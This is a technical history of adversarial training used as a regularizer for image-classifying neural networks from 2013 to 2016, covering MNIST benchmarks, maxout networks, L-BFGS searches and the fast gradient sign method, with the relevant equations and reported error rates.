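# Adversarial perturbations as a regularizer in early deep learning, 2013 to 2016

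## Test error, regularization and the MNIST benchmark around 2013

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly, choosing the alteration that most damages the model's predictions. Engineers now know it chiefly as a defence against people who tamper with inputs, but between 2013 and 2016 its first users mostly wanted to reduce errors on ordinary, unaltered data. Several groups reported that it did this for neural networks. They therefore treated the alterations as a *regularizer*, which is any change to training meant to lower error on unseen data, even if the model then fits the training data less well. How much their results matter depends on how researchers measured error at the time and how well existing regularizers already worked.

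### Training loss and test error

A neural network that classifies images is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. The network takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel brightnesses) and returns a probability for each possible label. The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ scores those probabilities against the correct label $y$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to $y$. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

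Training lowers the average loss over a set of labelled examples. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ on a small batch of examples, moves $\theta$ a short step against that gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times. The same calculation can also produce the gradient with respect to $x$, which measures how the loss would change if the pixels changed and the parameters stayed fixed. Ordinary training does not use this second gradient, but nearly all of the early adversarial work starts from it.

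Researchers minimize a network's training loss so that it will *generalize*, or perform well on inputs it has never seen. They estimate generalization by counting mistakes on a separate test set. The clean test error is the share of unaltered test examples that the model misclassifies. The word "clean" became necessary once people began testing on altered examples too. Test error is normally higher than training error because training picks the parameters to suit the training set. *Machine Learning Basics*, a draft chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, defines *underfitting* as failing to get the training error low enough and *overfitting* as having too large a gap between training and test error.

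The chapter illustrates overfitting by fitting a polynomial of degree nine to a few points from a quadratic curve. The polynomial passes through every training point exactly, but between two of them it has a deep valley that the true curve lacks, so it is badly wrong a short distance from the points it fits.

All of this assumes that the examples are independent of one another and that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution. Without that assumption, a good score on one set would be weak evidence of a good score on the other. Adversarial inputs fit the assumption poorly because an algorithm constructs them and they would almost never occur naturally. There was therefore no obvious reason why training on them should improve performance on ordinary test data, which is a large part of why the early results drew interest.

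### The regularizers already in use

By 2013 a practitioner had a fair-sized toolbox against overfitting. The oldest tool in it was weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = J(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

$w$ stands for the weights, the parameters that multiply a unit's inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, each training step shrinks every weight by a constant factor before making the usual update. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, another draft chapter of the same textbook, shows that over a whole training run, combinations of weights that strongly affect the loss stay nearly unchanged, while those that hardly affect it shrink towards zero. Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values instead tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

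Early stopping needs no change to the loss. The researcher sets aside part of the training data as a validation set and tracks the error on it during training. Typically that error falls and then rises, even as the training loss keeps falling, so the researcher keeps the parameters that gave the lowest validation error. The researcher can also use the validation set to choose settings such as $\lambda$ without looking at the test set.

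Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. Each time the network sees a training example, dropout switches off each hidden unit (each unit between the input and the output) with probability one half, so no unit can rely on a particular other unit to correct its errors. At test time all the units are present, and their outgoing weights are halved because twice as many are active. One can also read dropout as a computationally efficient way to average a vast number of different networks that share their weights.

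A fourth method adds a little random noise to each input during training. Small random changes to an input should not change the network's answer, and training on noisy inputs makes the network more robust to such changes. For some models, very small input noise has the same effect as a penalty on the size of the weights, which suggests that altering the data and altering the loss can be equivalent.

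Data augmentation creates new training examples by transforming old ones, for instance by shifting an image a few pixels and keeping its label. The designer has to know which transformations preserve the label. A photograph of a cat can safely be turned upside down, but a 6 would become a 9. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) contrasted ordinary augmentation, which uses changes expected in the test set, with their own method, adversarial training, which uses inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the model.

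### MNIST, with and without the picture

Most of the early evidence comes from MNIST, a dataset of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they built it because the original collection, from the US standards agency NIST, had a training set written by Census Bureau employees and a test set written by high-school students, whose digits were much harder to read. They mixed the two sources equally in both sets and made sure that no writer appeared in both.

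Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the MNIST digits back to their writers and found that 4,999 of the 10,000 test images came from 48 Census employees. Those images are very clean and cause few errors. Error rates in 2013 were about one per cent, so comparisons between methods depended on roughly a hundred digits, most of them in the half written by students.

Researchers competed on MNIST partly because it was convenient. The images come already centred and scaled, and everyone uses the same split between training and test images, so results from different laboratories can be compared directly. LeCun and his co-authors also kept a public table of scores, which runs from 12.0% error for a plain linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters all over an image). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*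 (2021) reports that MNIST is widely considered too easy for research, since the best models get all but a few pathological digits right.

The adversarial work mostly used a harder version of the benchmark, *permutation-invariant* MNIST, in which the method may not use the spatial arrangement of the pixels. If the 784 pixels of every image were shuffled by the same fixed rule, a person could no longer read the digits, but a permutation-invariant method would do just as well as before. This restriction excludes convolutional networks and training on shifted or distorted images. In the public table, the error of a network with one hidden layer of 800 units falls from 1.6% to 0.7% when its training set includes elastically distorted digits.

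The benchmark then tests the learning method with most of the human knowledge about images removed, which makes it fairly well suited to studying regularizers. Hinton, Osindero and Teh listed such results separately in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006). Nearest-neighbour matching, which gives each test digit the label of the most similar training digit, had an error rate between 2.8% and 4.4%. Their two best conventional networks had error rates a little over 1.5%, a support vector machine 1.4%, and their own deep belief network, which first learned a probability model of the digits, 1.25%.

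Dropout then considerably reduced the test error of conventional networks. Hinton and his co-authors started from a best published result of 160 errors on the 10,000 test digits. Dropping half the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130 errors, and also dropping a random fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

### Maxout and the 0.94% mark

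The network that adversarial training would later have to improve on came out of an attempt to design a better partner for dropout. A standard hidden unit computes one weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the rectified linear unit, already a common choice by then, that function returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and returns whichever is largest:

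$$h_i(x) = \max_{j \in \{1,\dots,k\}} z_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} = x^\top W_{\cdot ij} + b_{ij}$$

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the unit returns the larger of two linear functions. If training makes them $x$ and $0$, the unit behaves as a rectified linear unit, and if it makes them $x$ and $-x$, the unit returns the absolute value. With more linear functions, the unit can approximate any convex curve, so the network in effect learns the activation functions of its hidden units.

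Goodfellow (2013) had already tried the idea on permutation-invariant MNIST in *Piecewise Linear Multilayer Perceptrons and Dropout*, a two-page note from the Université de Montréal. Goodfellow took the dropout network with two hidden layers, kept 1,200 linear functions in each, and grouped them in fives, so that each layer passed on 240 outputs. This network made 94 mistakes. Goodfellow gave one practical reason to expect an improvement. A rectified linear unit whose sum is negative receives no training signal for that example, whereas in a group of five the function with the largest value always receives the signal.

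Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013), in *Maxout Networks*, gave the unit its name and reported the same score, 0.94%, for two maxout layers trained with dropout and a limit on the size of the weights. They chose their settings on the last 10,000 training digits. Once they had found the point at which validation error was lowest, they noted how well the model fitted the other 50,000 digits, and then went on training with all 60,000 until it fitted the validation digits equally well. Their comparison with the best published results on the permutation-invariant task looked like this:

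| Method | Clean test error |
|---|---|
| Rectified linear network with dropout | 1.05% |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | 0.95% |
| **Maxout network with dropout** | **0.94%** |
| Multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine | 0.91% |
| Deep convex network | 0.83% |
| Manifold tangent classifier | 0.81% |
| Deep Boltzmann machine with dropout | 0.79% |

Four methods in the table had error rates below maxout's 0.94%, and all of them drew on some model of what the inputs look like. A deep Boltzmann machine, for example, first learns a probability distribution over digit images without using the labels, then learns to classify. Maxout had the lowest error among methods that skip this first step, so 0.94% was the natural target for a new regularizer to beat, and 0.79% was the more ambitious one.

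A difference of a tenth of a percentage point on MNIST is only ten test digits, and chance alone can change the error count by several. When the dropout group fine-tuned a deep Boltzmann machine from five separate pretraining runs, the error counts ranged from 77 to 83. The 0.94% result was reported without such a range.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term *adversarial example* for an input altered by a small perturbation chosen to make a model err. The perturbation $r$ is a list of changes, one for each pixel, and the altered input is $x + r$. (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote $\eta$ instead of $r$.) Usually $r$ is chosen to raise the loss $J(\theta, x + r, y)$. Training on $x + r$ with the original label $y$ assumes that a person would still give it the same label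 as $x$, which is only safe to assume if $r$ is small.

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how we measure its size, and three measures are common. For example, suppose an image has three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the perturbation has size at most $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

| Norm | How it measures $r$ | Largest change to one pixel alone | Largest equal change to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
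| $L_1$ | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 | 0.1 each |
| $L_2$ | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.3 | about 0.17 each |
| $L_\infty$ | Largest absolute change | 0.3 | 0.3 each |

An $L_1$ limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the others. The $L_2$ norm, ordinary straight-line distance, allows more total change when it is spread over many pixels. The $L_\infty$ norm, also called the max norm, limits each pixel separately, so every pixel can change by the full 0.3 at the same time.

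The difference is modest with three pixels but grows quickly with the size of the image. On an MNIST digit, a perturbation that moves all 784 pixels by 0.25 has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.25, an $L_2$ size of 7 and an $L_1$ size of 196. A perturbation with an $L_2$ size of 0.25, spread evenly, would move each pixel by less than 0.01. A value of $\varepsilon$ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the norm, and perturbations described as "small" in two papers may change the images by very different amounts.

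Szegedy and his co-authors searched for perturbations with the smallest $L_2$ norm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy preferred the max norm, and based their argument on how cameras and files store pictures. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel changes by less than that, the file format does not distinguish $x$ from $x + r$, so a classifier should give them the same label. This argument covers only very small $\varepsilon$. For the much larger value of 0.25 that they used on MNIST, they relied on the observation that the digits are nearly pure black and white, so each pixel roughly represents "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits easily after a change of that size.

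## Feeding adversarial examples back into training, 2013

When Szegedy and colleagues introduced adversarial examples in December 2013, they also tried training on them. They had some reason to expect this to improve results on ordinary digits, because an example built to fool one network often fooled others, even those with a different number of layers or different training images. The examples therefore seemed to expose weaknesses shared by many networks, rather than quirks of a single training run, and training on them might repair those weaknesses.

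### Searching for the nearest mistake

For an image $x$ with $m$ pixels and a chosen wrong label $l$, Szegedy and his co-authors looked for the smallest change that makes the network $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition is the box constraint. It keeps every pixel between black and white, so that $x+r$ is still a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward because a predicted label jumps from one value to another and gives no useful gradient. They therefore replaced it with the loss for the wrong label:

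$$\min_r \; c\,\lVert r \rVert_2 + J(\theta, x + r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The number $c$ sets how heavily large perturbations are penalized. If it is too high, the best $r$ is too small to change the label, and if it is too low, $r$ is larger than it needs to be. The program has to try several values of $c$ to find a small perturbation that works. For each value it runs box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimization algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. The result is only approximate, since the loss of a neural network can have many local minima.

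Every step of L-BFGS needs a pass forward and back through the network, so a single adversarial example takes as much computation as many ordinary training passes over the same image. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed the search on a laptop. It took more than 2 seconds per MNIST digit on a small network without convolutions, and more than 50 seconds per image on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. At 2 seconds each, altering all 60,000 training digits once would take about 33 hours. The later fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient, took 10 milliseconds per digit, or ten minutes for the whole set. Training also keeps changing the parameters, so an adversarial example made an hour ago may no longer fool the network.

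### Hard negatives and a pool for each layer

Szegedy and his co-authors compared the plan to hard-negative mining, a standard way to train object detectors. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick trace the technique to work on face detection in the mid-1990s in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016). A detector may have to reject as many as 100,000 background regions for every real object, and most of those regions are easy to reject. The engineer starts with all the objects and a small random set of background regions, trains the detector, runs it on more images, adds its false alarms to the training set and trains again.

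Hard-negative mining can only collect mistakes on existing images, whereas the L-BFGS search can construct a mistake close to any training image. The constructed image's label is less certain, though, because an altered digit is simply given its original label, while a false alarm found by mining really is background.

Szegedy and his co-authors considered ordinary data augmentation statistically inefficient because the deformed copies of a digit are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training. A network that already handles small shifts gains little from seeing more of them. An adversarial search uses the network's current parameters, so it produces different examples as the network improves.

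The training program kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer. At the input, an example is an altered image. At a hidden layer, it is an altered list of activations, the outputs of that layer's units. To make one, the program fed a digit through the network up to that layer and searched for a small change to the activations that made the remaining layers err. The examples in each pool were used to train all the layers above. Throughout training, the program replaced a random part of the pool with new examples and mixed the pool with the original data.

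Replacing only part of the pool requires fewer L-BFGS runs, but some of the stored examples will be out of date. Shrivastava and colleagues describe the same difficulty in object detection, where deep networks need hundreds of thousands of updates and pausing them to search for hard examples slows training badly. They instead chose the hardest regions within each small batch, so the model stays fixed for only one batch. Adversarial training could work this way only once adversarial examples took little compute to generate.

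### What the MNIST experiment found

The network had two hidden layers of 100 units, ten outputs and no convolutions. It reached a test error below 1.2% when trained with the pools of adversarial examples and weight decay, but without dropout. A network of the same size had a test error of 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout.

On the 10,000 test digits, the network trained with adversarial examples made fewer than 120 mistakes, compared with 160 for weight decay and about 130 for dropout. The choice of test digits alone gives a count near 120 a standard deviation of about 11, and the random starting weights add more variation. The lead of forty-odd digits over weight decay is therefore decent evidence that the method had an effect. The lead of ten or so over dropout is weak evidence that it worked better than dropout, particularly without repeated runs.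 Szegedy and colleagues called the experiments preliminary. Their network also had a higher error rate than the much larger maxout network, which reached 0.94%. Goodfellow and colleagues later acknowledged that nobody had shown the procedure to improve on dropout on a state-of-the-art benchmark. They said this was partly because L-BFGS required so much computation that extensive experiments were difficult.

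Szegedy and his co-authors saw an improvement only when they perturbed the outputs of layers. Adversarial images had motivated the experiment, but training on them alone did not improve the network. Examples from the higher layers seemed much more useful than examples from the input or the lower layers.

Later evidence suggests that training on adversarial inputs can lower test error. In the DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors also looked for the smallest $L_2$ perturbation, but did so by repeatedly treating the network as linear. They took a trained network with hidden layers of 500 and 150 units and trained it for five more passes, using only MNIST digits altered by DeepFool. Its test error fell from 1.7% to 1.5%, while five more passes over unaltered digits left it at 1.7%. The other three networks they tested also improved. When they altered the digits with the fast gradient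 sign method instead, making perturbations more than three times as large on average, the first network's error rose to 4.9%. The size of the perturbation can evidently matter as much as the layer it is applied to.

### Penalizing each layer's sensitivity

Szegedy and his co-authors also suggested a regularizer that needs no adversarial examples at all. The *Lipschitz constant* of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. If layer $k$ computes $\phi_k$ and has Lipschitz constant $L_k$, then for any input $a$ and change $r$

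$$\lVert \phi_k(a + r) - \phi_k(a) \rVert_2 \le L_k \lVert r \rVert_2$$

If layer $k$ can magnify a change to its input by at most $L_k$, the whole network can magnify a change to the image by at most the product $L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K$. With three layers that each at most double a change, a perturbation of size 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.8. A small enough product rules out adversarial perturbations below a certain size, but a large product proves little, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" proposed penalizing each layer's bound, which might lower test error.

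Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, carried out what amounts to this proposal. For a layer of rectified linear units, the spectral norm $\sigma(W_k)$ of the weight matrix, meaning the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, is an upper bound on $L_k$. They added the squares of these norms to the average training loss:

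$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma(W_k)^2$$

Weight decay shrinks a matrix in all directions, whereas this penalty acts only on the direction of greatest stretching. Yoshida and Miyato also saw an advantage over adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive around the training images, while a limit on the weights applies everywhere, including around test images. The table below shows their test accuracies with ordinary batches of 64 images. The adversarial column is for training on perturbed inputs, and CIFAR-100 and STL-10 are two more sets of small photographs.

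| Network and dataset | No regularizer | Weight decay | Adversarial training | Spectral norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 88.4% | **90.4%** |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 62.6% | **67.2%** | 62.7% | 66.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.5% | **71.8%** | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 72.4% | 72.3% | 70.7% | **73.5%** |

The spectral norm penalty helped every network, but plain weight decay did slightly better on CIFAR-100. The penalty was consistently the best of the four methods only with very large batches of 4,096 images. The 2013 suggestion was therefore sound, but hardly a replacement for the existing tools.

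Some later, stricter versions divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm so that no layer can magnify a change. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, note that such constraints often make a network less expressive. Rectified linear units already discard negative values, and if the weights also cannot magnify anything, the network may respond too weakly to differences that matter.

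### Input or hidden layers

The claim that higher layers are the best place to perturb did not hold up well at first. Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, usually got better results by perturbing the input alone. They had switched to maxout networks, whose activations have no upper limit, so training could easily make a fixed perturbation harmless by making the activations very large.

A little algebra shows why this costs the network nothing. Let $\phi$ be a rectified linear unit, let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the weights below and above it, and ignore the constant terms. Multiplying the lower weights by $a > 0$ and dividing the upper ones by $a$ leaves every clean prediction unchanged, but a perturbation $r$ of the hidden layer now has less effect:

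$$\frac{W_2}{a}\bigl(\phi(a W_1 x) + r\bigr) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x) + \frac{W_2\, r}{a}$$

With $a = 10$, the perturbation has a tenth of the effect, but the network is no better at recognizing digits. This does not work for perturbations at the input, because training cannot rescale the pixels.

According to Goodfellow and his co-authors, the 2013 network was sigmoidal, so its activations stay between 0 and 1 and cannot grow in this way. This partly explains the disagreement. When they tried a model whose activations level off, perturbing the input and perturbing the hidden layers worked about equally well. The pools of stored examples may explain more of it. In the 2013 procedure, a stored example trains only the layers above it, so it does not train the layers below to enlarge their outputs. Nobody seems to have tested this second explanation directly.

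Goodfellow and his co-authors also tried rotating the vector of hidden activations instead of adding a perturbation to it. A rotation moves a long vector further than a short one, so enlarging the activations brings no benefit. They could train maxout networks this way, but the regularizing effect was much weaker than when they perturbed the input.

Perturbing the last hidden layer caused a separate problem. Only a linear function and the final conversion to probabilities lie above that layer, and a linear function cannot be flat around each training point while giving different answers at different points. It cannot learn to resist the perturbation, so training on such examples makes it fit the data worse. Goodfellow and his co-authors observed this underfitting, and their best results with hidden perturbations never involved the last hidden layer. This is hard to reconcile with the 2013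 report, because a network with two hidden layers has only one that could count as "higher", and it is the last one. Perhaps mixing in clean data and examples from other layers limited the underfitting, but the description of the experiment is too short to tell.

In *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015), Huang, Xu and colleagues trained networks on the most damaging perturbations they could find. They regarded the lower layers as learning a representation of the image and the upper layers as classifying it, and expected perturbing the representation to work better than perturbing the input. On MNIST, networks with two hidden layers had an error of 1.4% on unaltered digits when the representation was perturbed and 1.0% when the input was. The two networks had different layer sizes, so that gap is hard to interpret. The CIFAR-10 result is clearer. Perturbing the representation gave an error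 of 16.8%, against 11.0% for perturbing the input and 11.3% for normal training.

Underfitting by a purely linear top layer can't explain this, because a hidden layer of 2,048 units remained above the perturbation. Huang and colleagues' explanation was that their trained networks magnified a small change to the image into a much larger change in the representation. A perturbation of the representation therefore has to be large to match even a small change to the image, and training against large perturbations lowers accuracy.

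Much of the conflict therefore comes from differences in scale. A perturbation of 0.25 has a fixed relative size for pixels between 0 and 1, but in a hidden layer it could be enormous or negligible, and its relative size changes during training. *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (2017) makes the perturbation at each layer proportional to the range of the gradients there, and reuses gradients from the previous batch to save time. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 89.4% to 91.2%. With fast gradient sign perturbations, perturbing the intermediate layers gave 90.9%, while perturbing the input gave 88.7%, which was worse than no adversarial training. Under the strongest attack on the input, however, perturbing the input during training gave the better result, 77.1% compared with 69.9% for the intermediate layers. The best layer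 to perturb thus depends partly on whether the goal is fewer mistakes on ordinary images or more resistance to altered ones.

The same group found that accuracy rose from 89.5% to 91.3% as they extended the perturbations from the lowest layers to the whole convolutional part of the network. That fits the 2013 observation, but it does not separate the effect of perturbing higher layers from the effect of perturbing more layers.

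Even when the scale of the perturbations is controlled, there is no single best layer to perturb. Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, allows smaller perturbations in lower layers because the layers above magnify them. On CIFAR-100, perturbing the output of the third stage of a deep network, below the final classifier, gave the lowest error. This is indirect evidence about adversarial training, since Li's method raises the loss only for hard classes and lowers it for the rest. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) limits perturbations to a fixed proportion of the size of the activations, so enlarging the activations gives the network no advantage. Under that limit, perturbing most early layers of a text classifier worked fairly well, and perturbing the third layer worked best.

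## The fast gradient sign objective in maxout and other networks

Adversarial training became practical in December 2014, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the slow L-BFGS search with a single gradient calculation. Making an adversarial example then took about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so they could make new ones for every batch and experiment on networks that were already among the best on MNIST. Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network later reached 0.78%.

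### Deriving the step

The derivation assumes that the loss is nearly linear close to a training image. Let $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation $r$,

$$J(\theta, x + r, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i r_i\, g_i$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $r$, so the most damaging perturbation is the one that makes the sum largest. Under a max-norm limit, each $r_i$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever happens to the other pixels, so we can maximize each term of the sum separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $r_i = \varepsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is $r_i = -\varepsilon$. If $g_i$ is zero, changing the pixel has no effect, and by convention $r_i$ is zero too. In one line,

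$$r = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Suppose an image has three pixels with gradient $(0.5, -2, 0.1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, and the loss should rise by about $0.05 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.26$. The third pixel changes as much as the second, although its gradient is one-twentieth as large, because the max norm limits each pixel separately.

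With $n$ pixels and an average gradient magnitude of $m$, the predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the predicted rise is 1.96, which would cut the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to about 0.13. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that many small effects adding up in this way were the main cause of adversarial examples. Researchers had previously attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

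A real network is not linear, so the fast gradient sign step only approximates the worst perturbation. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that the approximation is still good because engineers deliberately build networks out of nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Rectified linear and maxout units are linear in pieces, and people tune sigmoid networks to operate mostly in the range where the sigmoid is almost straight. The paper's experiments supported this argument. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a single step made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a step of 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15%. The paper also plotted a network's scores for the ten classes as one digit moved steadily along its sign direction, and the scores changed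 in long straight segments.

The formula is cruder than the 2013 search. It gives every example the same $\varepsilon$ instead of looking for the smallest perturbation that works, and it allows pixel values outside the range from black to white.

### The mixed objective and one training step

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted average of the loss at the clean input and the loss at the perturbed one:

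$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\bigl(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\bigr)$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not try other values. For the maxout network on MNIST they used $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the range from black to white. The perturbed digit keeps its original label $y$.

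For each batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. It runs the images forward through the network and computes the clean loss.
2. It runs the gradient calculation backward through the network. This gives the gradient with respect to the parameters, as in ordinary training, and, with one more step back to the input, the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. It adds $\varepsilon$ to each pixel whose gradient is positive and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each pixel whose gradient is negative.
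4. It runs the altered images forward and backward to get a second parameter gradient.
5. It averages the two parameter gradients and updates the parameters.

Training on the fast gradient sign objective takes two forward and two backward passes per update, where ordinary training takes one of each. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) estimated that a straightforward implementation therefore roughly doubles the training time. But the adversarial examples can't become outdated, as those in the 2013 pools could, because the program generates each one for the current parameters and uses it only once.

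The perturbation depends on the parameters, since different parameters would give a different gradient and perhaps different signs. A full calculation of how the perturbed loss changes with $\theta$ therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} J(\theta, x + r(\theta), y) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x + r, y) + \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x J(\theta, x + r, y)$$

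The first part of the gradient is the ordinary parameter gradient at the altered image. The second accounts for how the perturbation changes with the parameters. Because the sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, its derivative is either zero or undefined, so the second part vanishes and training treats the perturbation as a constant.

Because of this simplification, an update can make the network resist the current perturbation and still leave it open to the next one. For example, if the gradient at a pixel is 0.001, the program adds 0.25 to that pixel. If the next update changes the gradient to −0.001, the program will subtract 0.25 instead, but the parameter gradient used for that update doesn't account for the switch. Training has to correct for this in later batches.

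### From 0.94% to 0.78% on MNIST

The first experiment used the previous year's maxout network, with 240 units in each of its two hidden layers, and kept dropout. Adding the adversarial term reduced the clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. The first version of the paper contained only this result.

In the final version, Goodfellow and colleagues improved on it with a larger network that had 1,600 units in each hidden layer. They enlarged the layers because the original network still misclassified some adversarial versions of its training digits, which meant it was underfitting the harder task. When trained without adversarial examples, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%, worse than the smaller one.

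They also changed the rule for early stopping. With adversarial training, the error on the validation digits levelled off and then hardly moved, so it was a poor guide to when to stop. The error on adversarial versions of those digits was still changing, so they used it to choose the number of passes through the data. They then retrained on all 60,000 digits for that number of passes.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports five training runs with different random seeds for the starting weights, batches and dropout masks. Four had a test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. This was the lowest published error on permutation-invariant MNIST, although the paper calls it statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of the deep Boltzmann machine with dropout.

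With adversarial training, the error rate fell by about a tenth in the small network and by nearly a third, from 1.14% to 0.78%, in the large one. This is what we would expect if the method regularizes, because the larger network had more overfitting to correct. However, the large network's result also depended on the new stopping rule, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not report a run with adversarial training and ordinary early stopping, so we cannot separate the two effects.

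Adversarial training also reduced the network's error on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Both figures are for examples made for the network being tested, with the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 used in training. Examples made for the original network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, while examples made for the adversarially trained network produced an error rate of 40.9% on the original. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still high, at 81.4%.

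Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the weights from the pixels to each hidden unit as small images, and found those of the adversarially trained network much more localized and easier to interpret than those of the normally trained one. The form of the perturbation may explain this. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, so ordinary training barely changes the weights attached to them, and these weights can stay near their initial values. The sign step moves these pixels by 0.25, as much as any others. Any weight left on them then raises the training loss, so training should shrink it.

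### What the control experiments measured

Any disturbance of the inputs, or any pressure towards smaller weights, might have helped as much as training on the worst alterations of the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several alternatives but did not measure the same thing each time.

Goodfellow et al. also tested random noise as a comparison for adversarial training, and found that it gave practically no resistance to fast gradient sign examples. They trained one maxout network on digits in which each pixel moved up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, with the direction chosen at random, and another on digits in which each pixel moved by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. On fast gradient sign examples, the first had an error rate of 86.2% and the second 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

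In the linear approximation, if all $n$ pixels have a gradient of magnitude $m$, the sign step raises the loss by $\varepsilon m n$, because every pixel contributes in the same direction. If each pixel's sign is instead chosen at random, most contributions cancel, and the change in loss averages zero with a typical size of $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For $n = 784$, the random change is typically about 28 times smaller, and half the time it lowers the loss, which makes the example easier. On this view, adversarial training searches through all the noisy versions of a digit and trains only on the one that is hardest to classify.

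These noise figures are all error rates on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave no clean test error for the networks trained with noise, yet their summary lists noise among the simpler regularizers that failed to reproduce the effect of adversarial training. The published results support that conclusion for resistance to adversarial examples, but they don't show how much of the reduction in clean test error, from 0.94% to 0.84%, training with noise could have achieved.

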